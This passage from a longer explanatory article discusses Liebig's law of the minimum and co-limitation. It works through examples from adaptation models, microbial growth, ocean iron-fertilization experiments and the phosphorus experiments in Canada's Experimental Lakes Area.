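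Say the pressures are 9 for nitrogen, 6 for phosphorus and 2 for water, and the organism has 5 units of effort, each of which lowers one pressure by 1. At first only nitrogen limits growth, so the organism spends 3 units bringing its pressure down to 6. Nitrogen and phosphorus are now tied, and lowering only one of them would achieve nothing, so the organism splits its last 2 units between them. The pressures end at 5, 5 and 2, and both nitrogen and phosphorus now limit growth. With 11 units, all three pressures would end at 2.

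An adapting organism follows the strict rule at each step, putting its effort into the worst shortage until another is just as bad. Once the organism is well adapted, the rule no longer seems to hold. In *Correlations, Risk and Crisis*, Gorban, Smirnova and Tyukina (2009) describe the paradox that if the law holds for an organism and an environment paired at random, adaptation will make as many factors as possible equally important.

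The same example shows why the length of an experiment matters. Suppose fertilizer lowers the nitrogen pressure, the phosphorus pressure or both by 4. The table gives the worst remaining pressure, so lower numbers mean better growth.

| Fertilizer | Before the organism shifts its effort | After it shifts its effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Nitrogen | 5 | 3 |
| Phosphorus | 5 | 4 |
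| Both | 2 | 1.3 |

Before the organism shifts its effort, adding either nutrient alone has no effect, which is called simultaneous co-limitation. After the shift, adding either one increases growth, because the organism can spend the effort this frees on getting the other. This is called independent co-limitation, even though the worst shortage alone determines growth both before and after the shift.

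There is some direct evidence for this kind of adjustment. *Dynamic and Thermodynamic Models of Adaptation* (Gorban, Tyukina and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of water fleas (daphnids), which may respond to an unbalanced diet by absorbing more of the scarce nutrient and less of the one in excess. But the model's single budget of effort is a strong assumption. It comes from the physiologist Hans Selye's idea of "adaptation energy", which he could never measure. Gorban and colleagues treat this energy as a pool of resources that the organism can exchange for one another up to a point. Where it cannot exchange them, one shortage continues to limit growth. Droop's algae had time to adjust to their steady conditions, yet a single nutrient still controlled their growth.

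Adaptation may also move an organism towards Liebig's law, which is the inverse of the paradox. If two pressures make each other worse, the organism's best strategy may be to put all its resources into resisting one of them, which leaves the other as the single limit. Gorban and colleagues say that this mechanism still needs a direct experimental test.

### Why more of a nutrient helps less and less

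Growth curves for microbes usually bend gradually, without the sharp break that a strict law of the minimum would produce. In *Global constraint principle for microbial growth laws*, Yamagishi and Hatakeyama (2025) attribute this to how a cell divides up its internal resources. They assume that cells have evolved to run their reactions at the rates that maximize growth. The cell must balance the production and use of each internal chemical, cannot take in more nutrient than is available, and has limited protein, volume and membrane area.

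From these assumptions they prove that extra nutrient never reduces growth, and that each extra unit adds no more than the one before it. The first result holds because a cell with more nutrient can still do everything it could do with less. To prove the second, they show that a nutrient's shadow price, the extra growth from one more unit, cannot rise as the nutrient becomes more plentiful.

The second result also follows from a shorter argument. The cell could combine its best plan at a low supply with its best plan at a high supply, running each at half strength. This combination obeys all the limits at the midpoint supply and gives the average of the two growth rates. The best plan at the midpoint must give at least that growth rate, so the curve cannot bend upwards.

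A small example shows how the growth curve bends as one input after another becomes limiting. Suppose a cell has 40 units of protein and two pathways for using glucose. For each unit of glucose, the efficient pathway yields 2 units of growth but ties up 4 units of protein, while the wasteful pathway yields 1 unit of growth and ties up 1 unit of protein.

| Glucose supply | What the cell does | Extra growth per extra unit of glucose |
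| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 10 | Uses only the thrifty pathway | 2 |
| 10 to 40 | Moves protein to the wasteful pathway | 2/3 |
| Above 40 | Uses only the wasteful pathway, with all its protein busy | 0 |

At a glucose supply of 10, growth is 20 and all the protein is in use. In a cell with only the thrifty pathway, growth would stay at 20 however much glucose was added, as the strict rule predicts. In the cell with two pathways, growth continues to rise to 40, but each extra unit of glucose adds a third as much growth as before. Between glucose supplies of 10 and 40, extra glucose and extra protein would each increase growth, so the two co-limit it.

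Yamagishi and Hatakeyama picture this as a barrel whose staves spread outwards in steps. The barrel widens at each new limit, so the same amount of added water raises the level less.

They checked the result with computer models of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that limited its protein, its internal volume or its membrane area. In each model, growth rose with glucose in a series of straight segments, each flatter than the last. When they reduced the oxygen or ammonium supply in the protein model, the start of the curve stayed the same but the later part dropped. These simulations illustrate the theorem more than they test it, because they solve the same kind of optimization problem that the proof covers.

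The evidence from living cells is more limited. An older chemostat experiment with reduced nitrogen showed a similar drop, but Yamagishi and Hatakeyama call the agreement qualitative and say that further experiments are essential. A press release from ELSI, Hatakeyama's institute in Tokyo, goes further, saying that agreement with laboratory experiments confirmed the model's accuracy. The theory also assumes that cells grow optimally, so it may fail when they don't, for example when acids or alcohols reach toxic concentrations or when cells grow very slowly.

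### Where the strict rule still works

The strict law of the minimum works best for a single kind of organism or machine that needs its inputs in fixed proportions and has no time to adjust. Several inputs can limit growth at once in flexible cells, organisms that shift their effort, and communities that change their mix of species. Even so, the scarcest input is a sensible place to start. *Law of the Minimum Paradoxes* recommends including the most important factors first and adding others only with good reason.

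Many models of crops, the carbon cycle and the oceans still use the strict rule, according to *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum*. The rule has predicted growth with mixed success. O'Neill and colleagues compared it with other rules on eleven sets of growth data and preferred an additive model, which gave better predictions overall.

A machine that copies one unchanging design would need its inputs in more fixed proportions than any alga does, so it would be a good candidate for the strict rule that only one input limits growth at a time.

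## Iron in the ocean

The surface waters of the subarctic North Pacific, the equatorial Pacific and the Southern Ocean around Antarctica hold plenty of nitrate and phosphate all year but few plankton. These three regions make up about a third of the world's ocean. Oceanographers estimate the amount of plant plankton from its green pigment, chlorophyll, so they call these regions high-nutrient, low-chlorophyll waters. If nitrogen or phosphorus limited growth there, the plankton would have used it up.

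The minimum formula shows how growth could be limited by an input that plankton need only in traces. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2018), in *Ocean iron fertilization experiments*, list the nutrients in a patch of the Southern Ocean south of Australia just before the 1999 SOIREE experiment. The table compares them with what plankton need, using the Redfield ratio for nitrogen and phosphorus and a widely used estimate of 10 iron atoms per million carbon atoms.

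| Element | Supply (micromoles per litre) | Carbon it could support (micromoles per litre) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nitrogen | 25 | 166 |
| Phosphorus | 1.5 | 159 |
| Iron | 0.00008 | 8 |

The iron would run out after about a twentieth of the growth that the other two elements allow.

### Martin's hypothesis

Around 1990, the oceanographer John Martin proposed that a lack of iron limits the growth of phytoplankton (plant plankton) in major nutrient-rich waters (Boyd, Jickells and colleagues, 2007, *Mesoscale Iron Enrichment Experiments 1993–2005*). He also thought that iron helped to cause the low carbon dioxide levels of the ice ages. More iron-rich dust blew into the sea then, so plankton could have grown faster, taken up more carbon and carried it into the deep ocean when they sank. Boyd and colleagues estimate that dust supplied about ten times as much iron to the Southern Ocean then as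 it does today, and that the extra growth could explain perhaps 30% of an 80 parts per million drop in carbon dioxide, or about 24 parts per million.

The first tests took place in bottles on ships, where plankton grew faster with added iron. Critics objected that a bottle shuts out the larger animals that eat plankton, so growth in a bottle might not mean growth in the sea. The next step was to fertilize a patch of open ocean with iron.

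### Why a common element is scarce in seawater

Iron is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, making up about 5% of it. Yet these three regions typically hold less than 0.2 nanomoles of dissolved iron per litre (a nanomole is a thousandth of a micromole), or about 11 kilograms in a cubic kilometre of water.

Dissolved iron is scarce in the ocean mainly because oxygen in seawater turns iron into a form that barely dissolves and collects into rust-like particles. Iron also sticks to other particles, which carry it out of the sunlit layer as they sink. Most of the iron that stays dissolved is bound to organic molecules.

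Dust from deserts and other dry land replaces some of the loss, but much of the open ocean is far from any source. Water rising from the deep brings iron too, along with nitrate and phosphate, but not always enough to match them. Oceanographers measure the mismatch with a quantity called Fe*:

$$\text{Fe}^* = [\text{Fe}] - r\,[\text{PO}_4]$$

The square brackets mean concentrations, and $r$ is the number of iron atoms that plankton take up per atom of phosphorus. If Fe* is negative, iron will run out before phosphate. With the SOIREE figures, plankton would need 1.59 nanomoles of iron per litre to use all the phosphate, and the water held 0.08, so Fe* is about −1.5.

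Melting ice was another suspected source of iron. In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University sampled meltwater at the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica and found several times less iron than earlier estimates had assumed. Most of the iron that feeds algae there comes from deep water and sediments, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Thought Antarctic Ice Melt Helped Fight Climate Change. It Doesn’t* (2026). The team sampled only one ice shelf, but much of the earlier work relied on models.

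Dissolved iron is an imperfect measure of the iron available to plankton. 21NOTICIAS's *El reciclaje biológico del hierro es clave para la captura de carbono* (2026) reports on a study led by Luis Laglera, who sampled the upper ocean south of the Antarctic Polar Front. Dissolved iron matched the distribution of plankton poorly. Iron in slowly sinking dead cells and animal droppings matched it much better, because this iron returns to the water fast enough to feed a bloom that is still growing. Iron in desert dust may be much harder for plankton to use.

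### Adding iron to the open ocean

Researchers ran thirteen major iron-fertilization experiments between 1993 and 2009. They dissolved iron sulfate, a cheap farm fertilizer, in acidified seawater and pumped it into a ship's wake. In all but one experiment they also released sulfur hexafluoride, an inert gas that let them track the fertilized patch as it drifted and compare it with the surrounding water.

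The table lists eight of the thirteen, with figures from Yoon and colleagues. The last column shows the fall in dissolved inorganic carbon, which plankton take up as they grow.

| Experiment | Place and year | Iron added (kg) | First patch (km²) | Days | Chlorophyll, before and at its highest (mg per m³) | Fall in dissolved carbon (micromoles per litre) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
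| IronEx I | Equatorial Pacific, 1993 | 450 | 64 | 10 | 0.24 to 0.65 | 6 |
| IronEx II | Equatorial Pacific, 1995 | 450 | 72 | 17 | 0.15–0.20 to 4.0 | 27 |
| SOIREE | Southern Ocean, 1999 | 1,745 | 50 | 13 | 0.25 to 2.0 | 15–18 |
| SEEDS I | Northwest Pacific, 2001 | 350 | 80 | 13 | 0.8–0.9 to 21.8 | 58 |
| SOFeX North | Southern Ocean, 2002 | 1,712 | 225 | 40 | 0.15 to 2.6 | 14 |
| SOFeX South | Southern Ocean, 2002 | 1,260 | 225 | 28 | 0.3 to 3.8 | 21 |
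| EIFEX | Southern Ocean, 2004 | 2,820 | 167 | 39 | 0.7 to 3.2 | 13.5 |
| LOHAFEX | Southern Ocean, 2009 | 4,000 | 300 | 40 | 0.5 to 1.25 | – |

IronEx I gave a weak result. The suspected causes were a shortage of another nutrient, rapid loss of the iron, too little light, or grazing by animal plankton. Dissolved iron in the middle of the patch had fallen from 3.6 to 0.25 nanomoles per litre in about four days, and the patch had sunk beneath neighbouring water. IronEx II used the same total amount of iron in the same region, but split it into three doses over a week. Chlorophyll rose more than twentyfold. Diatoms, large single-celled algae with glassy shells, increased nearly 70-fold in eight days, while the smallest plankton less than doubled.

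Twelve of the thirteen experiments took place in high-nutrient, low-chlorophyll waters, and chlorophyll at least doubled in all twelve. The other, FeeP, added iron and phosphate to a part of the subtropical Atlantic with almost no nitrate, and chlorophyll rose from 0.06 to 0.07. The law of the minimum would predict little growth there, since neither addition supplied the missing nitrogen, but the researchers watched for a bloom for only a short time.

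The cells' photosynthesis also responded. Researchers can estimate how efficiently plankton use light by shining light on them and measuring how much they give back as fluorescence. The usual measure runs from about 0.2 in badly iron-starved cells to 0.65 in well-supplied ones. At all the high-nutrient sites, it was about 0.33 or less before iron was added. In both IronEx experiments it rose sharply within a day and reached about 0.6 on the second day. A new population of algae could not have grown that quickly, so the cells already in the water must have been short of iron.

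A more recent study by Heshani Pupulewatte of Rutgers shows part of the mechanism. She spent 37 days on a research ship in the South Atlantic and Southern Ocean during 2023 and 2024. SciTechDaily's *The Oxygen You’re Breathing May Depend on Iron Dust* reports that iron shortage disconnected up to 25% of the plankton's light-gathering proteins from the parts of the cell that turn light into chemical energy. When she gave the plankton iron, the proteins reconnected.

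Together, these findings are very strong evidence that iron limits growth in these waters. They don't show how much growth a given amount of iron will produce, or what happens to the carbon afterwards.

### How much carbon a tonne of iron supports

At 10 iron atoms per million carbon atoms, each iron atom supports 100,000 carbon atoms. An iron atom weighs more than a carbon atom (55.8 units against 12), so one tonne of iron could support

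$$1\ \text{tonne} \times 100{,}000 \times \frac{12}{55.8} \approx 21{,}500\ \text{tonnes of carbon}$$

Plankton need about 46 grams of iron for each tonne of carbon, so iron fertilization attracted people who wanted a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

The measured uptake is much smaller. In SOFeX South, dissolved carbon fell by 21 micromoles per litre in a surface layer about 45 metres deep. Over the original patch of 225 square kilometres, that comes to about 2,550 tonnes of carbon, or roughly 2,000 tonnes for each tonne of iron added. This crude estimate is probably too low, because the patch spread as it mixed with the surrounding water and more carbon dioxide entered from the air. But the patch would have had to take up about ten times as much carbon to match the theoretical figure.

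The amount of carbon that sinks is smaller still. In the ratios Boyd and colleagues collected, 310 to 2,100 iron atoms were added for every million carbon atoms exported from the surface. That is only 100 to 700 tonnes of carbon per tonne of iron. They warn that the yield per tonne of iron actually used could be at least twice as high, because much of the added iron quickly left the patch. *The case for ocean iron fertilization field trials* (Buesseler, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates of 1,000 to 8,000 tonnes for the carbon that sank below the surface layer in the earlier experiments. The iron in EIFEX alone could in theory have supported about 60,000 tonnes of carbon.

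The simplest of several explanations for the gap is that iron is lost. Some of it forms particles, some sticks to other particles, and some spreads into the surrounding water until it is too dilute to have much effect. Most of the experiments therefore added iron more than once.

Plankton's iron requirement also varies. In iron-rich water, they may take up more iron than they need, as Droop's algae did with vitamin B12. Published iron-to-carbon ratios for plankton and sinking particles span three orders of magnitude, partly because methods differ. If the plankton in a fertilized patch took up 100 iron atoms per million carbon atoms instead of 10, a tonne of iron would support only 2,150 tonnes of carbon, which is close to the rough figure for SOFeX South.

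Grazing and decay then return much of the carbon to the water before it can sink far. On day 24 of SERIES, a 2002 experiment in the Gulf of Alaska, traps caught 480 milligrams of carbon per square metre per day at 50 metres and 192 at 100 metres, a drop of about 60%. Buesseler and colleagues say that on average only about 10% of the sinking carbon reaches depths of 500 to 1,000 metres, where it can stay out of the atmosphere for a century or more. After a diatom bloom, the share can be five times higher.

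Most of the experiments also ended too soon to see much carbon sink. In EIFEX, the flow of carbon out of the top 100 metres stayed at about 340 milligrams per square metre per day for some 24 days, then rose to about 1,690 by day 32. Outside the patch it was about 520. The diatoms had clumped together and were sinking at around 500 metres a day, and at least half of the extra plankton sank to 1,000 metres. SOIREE lasted only 13 days and would have missed such an event. But EIFEX is the only experiment with clear evidence of large amounts of carbon reaching the deep ocean, so nobody knows how typical its result was.

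The theoretical figure of 21,500 tonnes assumes that plankton use each iron atom once, but recycling can let the same atom support growth several times. This happens when grazers and bacteria release the iron near the surface and new cells take it up, as in the waters that Laglera's team sampled. Most of the carbon in the eaten cells also returns to the water, however. A low yield of sunken carbon therefore counts against fertilization as a climate measure, but it isn't evidence against iron as the limiting input for growth.

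### What limits growth once there is enough iron

The first dose in SOIREE aimed to raise dissolved iron to 3.8 nanomoles per litre, enough in principle for plankton to take up 380 micromoles of carbon per litre. Phosphate would then have become the scarcest of the three elements, with enough for 159 micromoles of carbon. The plankton took up only 15 to 18 micromoles in 13 days, but the bloom was still growing when the ship left. They used nitrogen in about the expected proportion, since nitrate fell by 2.9 micromoles per litre, which corresponds to 19 micromoles of carbon under the Redfield ratio. In several other experiments, a new limit appeared within weeks.

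For diatoms, that limit is often silicate, which they need for their shells. In IronEx II, silicate fell from 5.1 to 1.1 micromoles per litre over eight days, and then the bloom began to shrink. In SERIES, chlorophyll began to fall on day 18 as silicate dropped below 2 micromoles per litre. Yoon and colleagues find that diatom blooms across the experiments declined rapidly once silicate fell below about that level.

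LOHAFEX started with silicate below that level. Its water held 20 micromoles of nitrate per litre, enough to support about 130 micromoles of carbon, but it held only 0.6 to 1.6 micromoles of silicate. The plankton in SOFeX South took up 4.0 micromoles of silicate for every 3.5 of nitrate. At that ratio, the diatoms in LOHAFEX could have built at most about 9 micromoles of carbon before the silicate ran out. The researchers added 4 tonnes of iron, more than in any other experiment, but chlorophyll rose only from 0.5 to 1.25, and diatoms stayed below 5% of the plant plankton.

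The other plankton in LOHAFEX needed no silicate and had plenty of nitrate and iron, so silicate alone can't explain the small bloom. Animals ate much of the new growth, and the law of the minimum doesn't account for losses such as grazing. The two SEEDS experiments show how much grazing can matter. Both were in almost the same part of the northwest Pacific at the same time of year, but SEEDS II had nearly five times the weight of copepods (small grazing crustaceans). Its chlorophyll peaked at 3 milligrams per cubic metre, against 21.8 in SEEDS I. SEEDS II also had a deeper surface layer, 28 metres against 8.5, so grazing may not account for the whole difference.

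The requirement for silicate varies, as the one for iron does. In experiments in bottles and at sea, diatoms needed less silica once they had enough iron, so adding iron can also make the silicate supply last longer. The requirement depends even more on which species grow. In EIFEX, heavily shelled diatoms became more common, and the plankton took up about 7 units of silicate for each unit of nitrate, compared with 1.1 in SOFeX South.

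Light is another possible limit, especially where wind stirs the surface water to a great depth. Plankton in such a layer spend much of their time in the dark. Boyd and colleagues calculate the average light $\bar I$ in a mixed layer of depth $z$ as

$$\bar I = I_0\,\frac{1 - e^{-Kz}}{Kz}$$

where $I_0$ is the light just below the surface and $K$ measures how quickly the water absorbs it. Take $K$ = 0.05 per metre as an example. Plankton in a 10-metre layer would get on average 79% of the surface light, and those in a 100-metre layer 20%. If a bloom then made the water absorb light twice as quickly, these figures would fall to 63% and 10%. So a bloom that starts because of extra iron can end up shading itself.

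The experiments loosely fit this. Chlorophyll concentrations were generally higher where the mixed layer was shallower. At its peak, SEEDS I had about seven times as much chlorophyll per litre as EIFEX, but EIFEX had a much deeper mixed layer, and both had about 250 milligrams under each square metre of sea. Sunlight enters through the surface, so similar totals per square metre would be expected if light limited the blooms. Two matching totals are weak evidence, however, and nutrients or grazing could also have stopped the blooms.

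Plants and algae need manganese to split water in photosynthesis, and oceanographers consider it a possible second limit in parts of the Southern Ocean. After IronEx I, researchers also suspected shortages of manganese, zinc and cadmium. IronEx II produced a large bloom in the same region without adding any of these metals, so a manganese shortage was probably not the problem there. The Southern Ocean experiments also added iron but no manganese, so they can't show whether adding manganese would have made their blooms larger.

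### Brief blooms and lasting ones

All of these experiments lasted between 10 and 40 days, so they may show only a short burst of growth after a sudden dose of iron. The plankton might return to their old level even if the iron kept coming, for instance because slow-breeding grazers had time to multiply. Small grazers can reproduce within days, but larger ones take months, longer than any of the experiments.

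Some parts of the Southern Ocean get extra iron naturally. Around the Kerguelen and Crozet islands, in the Indian Ocean sector, blooms persist in water surrounded by areas with few plankton. The islands and the shallow sea floor around them supply iron steadily, whereas the experiments added only a small, limited amount. Research cruises to both places in 2004 and 2005 found high rates of carbon export, according to Yoon and colleagues. This is good evidence that iron can sustain growth for months, but it is harder to interpret than an experiment because nobody controls what else the islands and the shallow water add.

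Dust, smoke and volcanic ash also carry iron out to sea. After the Australian fires of 2019–20, a large bloom appeared in the Southern Ocean downwind of the smoke. It covered a far larger area than any experimental patch and is hard to explain without some nutrient from the smoke, but smoke contains substances besides iron. Toro (2026) overstates the evidence in *Natural experiments prove phytoplankton carbon removal works* by arguing that dozens of such events have settled what happens when minerals reach nutrient-poor water. Boyd and colleagues found little evidence of blooms after dust storms over high-nutrient waters, probably in part because iron in dust dissolves less readily than the iron sulfate used in the experiments. Satellite images of a bloom also give little information about how much carbon reaches the deep ocean.

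### Plans for larger trials

The research experiments stopped after LOHAFEX in 2009. International rules now restrict large-scale commercial fertilization, and Yoon and colleagues wrote in 2018 that marine institutions feared bad publicity. A private iron release off western Canada in 2012 added to the controversy.

A group called Exploring Ocean Iron Solutions wants to resume iron fertilization experiments. Scientific American reported that the group hoped to begin trials over as much as 10,000 square kilometres of the northeast Pacific as soon as 2026. In a newer proposal, Buesseler and colleagues call for patches of more than 1,000 square kilometres and at least three to six months of observation, so that researchers can follow a bloom through its decline and check that the water returns to normal. A larger patch would also mix less with the surrounding water. In the earlier experiments,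 this mixing diluted the plankton and brought in nitrate and silicate.

Bigelow Laboratory for Ocean Sciences' *Scientists Make Case for Ocean Iron Fertilization Field Trials* (2026) describes a patch 30 to 50 kilometres on each side. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution names the Gulf of Alaska as a promising first site because researchers could compare results with decades of measurements from there. The Southern Ocean could probably store more carbon, but work there would cost more and raise harder questions of international governance.

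Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *New international coalition establishes shared principles for responsible research* (25 September 2026) announced a coalition to coordinate research on iron-based carbon removal, share information and set common standards. If a trial of the proposed length goes ahead, it could measure how much carbon the iron supports over a whole season, including any growth on recycled iron, which the short experiments could not track.

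## Phosphorus in lakes

Eutrophication is the overgrowth of algae in water that receives too many nutrients. The algae turn the water green and cloudy, and their decay uses up oxygen in the deep water, which can kill fish. By the mid-twentieth century, eutrophication had become common in European and North American lakes, and scientists disagreed about which nutrient caused it.

*Reducing Phosphorus to Curb Lake Eutrophication is a Success* (Schindler, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) reports that a 1967 symposium of the US National Academy of Sciences reached no consensus. In 1971 the International Joint Commission, which advises the United States and Canada on shared waters, recommended cutting phosphorus, partly for practical reasons. People supplied a larger share of the phosphorus entering Lakes Erie and Ontario than of the nitrogen, and treatment plants could already remove phosphorus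 cheaply.

Household detergents supplied about half of the phosphorus that people in Canada put into the lower Great Lakes, and 70% of the phosphorus that people in the United States put in. The detergent industry publicized papers that blamed carbon instead. A Canadian research magazine summarized the papers in an issue titled "We Hung Phosphorus Without a Fair Trial", with a noose on the cover.

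The industry had some evidence. Researchers had added nutrients to bottles of lake water and measured the algae's growth or photosynthesis over a few hours or days, and some of these tests showed that carbon was limiting.

### A lake with very little carbon

In the late 1960s the Canadian government set up the Experimental Lakes Area, a group of more than 50 small lakes in northwestern Ontario where scientists could fertilize whole lakes. In June 1969 they began with Lake 227, which covers 5 hectares and averages 4.4 metres deep. Its surface water held only about 50 micromoles of dissolved inorganic carbon per litre in midsummer, or 2 to 3% as much as the lower Great Lakes. This made it a strong test of whether a carbon shortage could prevent eutrophication.

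From 1970 to 1974 the researchers added 24.8 kilograms of phosphorus and 308 kilograms of nitrogen a year. The phosphorus came to about 0.5 grams per square metre a year, enough for algae containing about 20 grams of carbon at the Redfield ratio. If carbon was as scarce throughout the lake as in its surface water, the lake held only about 2.6 grams of it per square metre. If that carbon is treated as a fixed stock, the minimum formula predicts that growth would stop at about an eighth of what the phosphorus allowed.

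Schindler (1974) reported in *Eutrophication and Recovery in Experimental Lakes* that Lake 227 became "a teeming, green soup" within weeks. Unfertilized lakes nearby have 1 to 5 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre in midsummer, while Lake 227 often had more than 100 and briefly as much as 300. Gas exchange measurements showed that some of the extra carbon had come from the air.

Bottle tests on the lake's water still showed carbon limitation, which was accurate over a few days. According to Schindler, Hecky and colleagues (2008), in *Eutrophication of lakes cannot be controlled by reducing nitrogen input*, the carbon shortage slowed daily photosynthesis, but the algae kept accumulating until phosphorus limited their total. A bottle holds a fixed stock of carbon, whereas a lake keeps receiving carbon through its surface, and a test of a few days is too short for that inflow to matter.

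Measuring phosphate in the water would also have been misleading, because the plankton took up added phosphate within minutes. Its concentration did not rise even as the lake filled with algae.

### The lake with a curtain

Lake 226 has two similar basins joined by a shallow neck. In 1973 the researchers sealed a vinyl curtain across the neck and fertilized both sides in 20 equal weekly doses, with sugar as the source of carbon. Only the northeast basin received phosphorus.

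| Basin | Carbon (g per m² per year) | Nitrogen | Phosphorus | Algae by September 1973 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northeast | 6.05 | 3.16 | 0.59 | Thick bloom of the cyanobacterium *Anabaena spiroides* |
| Southwest | 6.05 | 3.16 | 0 | Mostly diatoms, about as many as before |

Cyanobacteria, often called blue-green algae, are bacteria that photosynthesize. An aerial photograph showed the bloom covering one side of the lake and the other side clear, which was strong evidence for controlling phosphorus.

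The longer record is less clear. *Phytoplankton Community Responses to Nutrient Addition in Lake 226* (Findlay and Kasian, 1987) reports that over eight years the mass of algae rose four- to eightfold in the basin with added phosphorus, but also two- to fourfold in the basin without it. If phosphorus were the only limiting input, adding carbon and nitrogen alone should not have increased the algae. *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* (Schindler, 2012) attributes the increase in the second basin to phosphorus that leaked past the curtain on several occasions and to more that entered from the surrounding land after a forest fire. This explanation is plausible, but it would mean that the experiment's control was contaminated.

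Other lakes give cleaner evidence. From 1981 to 1986, researchers studying acid rain added nitric acid, which contains nitrogen, to one basin of Lake 302 and sulphuric acid to the other. Chlorophyll stayed similar in the two basins, and the unused nitrogen built up as nitrate. In Lake 304 the researchers switched phosphorus on and off:

- In 1971 and 1972 they added phosphorus, nitrogen and carbon, and algae bloomed.
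- In 1973 and 1974 they added only nitrogen and carbon, and the algae returned to nearly their original level.
- In 1975 and 1976 they added phosphorus and nitrogen, and chlorophyll rose again.
- After that they added nothing, and the lake recovered quickly.

Chlorophyll followed the phosphorus each time, which would be hard to explain by chance or by a leak.

### Cutting off the nitrogen

After finding that carbon could be replaced from the air, the researchers tested whether nitrogen could be too. Plankton need about 16 atoms of nitrogen per atom of phosphorus (the Redfield ratio), or about 7 grams of nitrogen per gram of phosphorus. The first fertilizer in Lake 227 had a higher ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus. In 1975 the researchers cut the nitrogen to well below the Redfield ratio, and in 1990 they stopped adding it, while the phosphorus stayed roughly constant.

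| Years | Nitrogen added (kg per year) | Phosphorus added (kg per year) | Nitrogen per gram of phosphorus (g) | Nitrogen fixed from the air (g per m² per year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970–1974 | 308 | 24.8 | 12.4 | Negligible |
| 1975–1989 | 110 | 19.8–23.6 | 4.7–5.5 | 0.5–0.6 by the late 1980s |
| 1990–2005 | 0 | 23.6–31.9 | 0 | About 2 in 2004–2005 |

The last column refers to nitrogen fixation, the conversion of nitrogen gas, which most organisms can't use, into a form they can. Some cyanobacteria do this in cells called heterocysts, and the researchers estimated fixation by counting these cells. Nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria had been undetectable in Lake 227 before 1975, but they appeared in large numbers within weeks of the first cut.

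Schindler and colleagues found no significant difference in the average mass of algae between the three periods. But the yearly averages ranged from about 1,500 to 39,000 milligrams per cubic metre, so the comparison could have missed a moderate decline.

The lowest value, in 1996, occurred because the researchers had put pike in the lake, not because of fertilizer. The pike ate all the minnows, so the large water fleas that minnows eat multiplied and grazed down the algae, much as grazers did in some of the iron experiments.

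At the Redfield ratio, algae need about 3.4 grams of nitrogen per square metre each year to match 23.6 kilograms of phosphorus. Nitrogen fixation supplied at most about 2 grams, and the rest came from rain, run-off and nitrogen returning from the sediment. In his 2012 review, Schindler argued that critics were wrong to expect fixation to meet the algae's whole yearly demand, because algae can reuse nitrogen.

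### The limit today and the limit over decades

Carbon dioxide enters a lake from the air, and some cyanobacteria can take nitrogen from the air too. Phosphorus has no comparable gas, so it must come from the surrounding land or the lake's own sediment. In general, the lasting limit on growth is the input that no member of the system can bring in from outside.

Only a few members of a community need to be able to fetch an input, because the others can use it later. In Lake 227, cyanobacteria that cannot fix nitrogen tended to increase after the midsummer blooms of nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria, probably because they were living on recycled nitrogen.

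Ecologists call the nutrient that currently limits growth the proximate limiting nutrient, and the one that controls growth in the long run the ultimate limiting nutrient. The two can differ. Schindler imagined scientists who visit Lake 227 in midsummer and test its water in bottles, unaware that for 22 years the only fertilizer added to it has been phosphorus. They would find extreme nitrogen limitation and recommend cutting nitrogen inputs.

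A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let $N$ be the nitrogen in a lake and $N^*$ the amount that would match its phosphorus. Run-off brings in $I$ units of nitrogen a year. The lake loses a fraction $\lambda$ of its nitrogen each year, through its outflow, through burial in the sediment, and through denitrification, in which bacteria turn nitrate back into nitrogen gas. Each year, cyanobacteria supply a fraction $f$ of the gap between $N^*$ and $N$. As long as there is a gap, the nitrogen settles at

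$$N = \frac{I + fN^*}{f + \lambda}$$

For $N^*$ = 100, $I$ = 10 and $\lambda$ = 0.2, the table gives the growth after the lake has settled, as a percentage of what the original phosphorus could support.

| Nitrogen fixation | Before any cut | Nitrogen in run-off halved | Phosphorus halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None ($f$ = 0) | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Weak ($f$ = 0.1) | 67 | 50 | 50 |
| Strong ($f$ = 0.8) | 90 | 85 | 50 |

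Nitrogen is the proximate limit in all three lakes before any cut, so a bottle test would give the same result for each, but the best policy depends on the strength of nitrogen fixation. Without fixation, only cutting nitrogen works. With weak fixation, cutting nitrogen and cutting phosphorus work equally well. With strong fixation, cutting phosphorus has a large effect and cutting nitrogen has little.

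Much of the modern dispute is about how large $f$ is compared with $\lambda$ in real lakes. In the model, phosphorus eventually has almost complete control of a lake with fast fixation and slow losses, while a lake with slow fixation and fast losses can stay short of nitrogen indefinitely.

### The case for cutting nitrogen too

In 2012 Schindler cited estimates that controlling both nitrogen and phosphorus in the Baltic Sea would cost 3.1 billion euros, compared with 0.21 to 0.43 billion for phosphorus alone.

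Lewis and Wurtsbaugh argued in 2008 that evidence had eroded the "phosphorus paradigm". They used early data from the Experimental Lakes Area, in which lakes that received both nitrogen and phosphorus had more chlorophyll than Lake 261, which received only phosphorus. Schindler replied that Lake 261 had received much less phosphorus than the others, and for only four years. Its nitrogen and algae at least doubled and might have kept rising. His reply weakens the comparison, but it doesn't show that Lake 261 would have caught up.

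Paerl, Scott and colleagues (2016), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, collected 20 whole-lake fertilization experiments and found a much larger average response to nitrogen and phosphorus together than to either alone. These experiments address the complaint that the evidence for nitrogen comes only from bottle experiments, such as the week-long plankton tests that Elser and colleagues pooled. But the doses differed between experiments, and the lakes were all northern and initially poor in nutrients. Short experiments also exaggerate the advantage of adding both nutrients if nitrogen fixation takes years to make up a shortage.

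Their argument about mechanism seems stronger. Denitrification speeds up as a lake becomes more eutrophic, because rotting algae feed the denitrifying bacteria and remove the oxygen that would inhibit them. Heavy phosphorus pollution can therefore increase the loss of nitrogen as well as the demand for it. Fixing nitrogen also takes a lot of energy, so cyanobacteria avoid it when they can get nitrate or ammonium.

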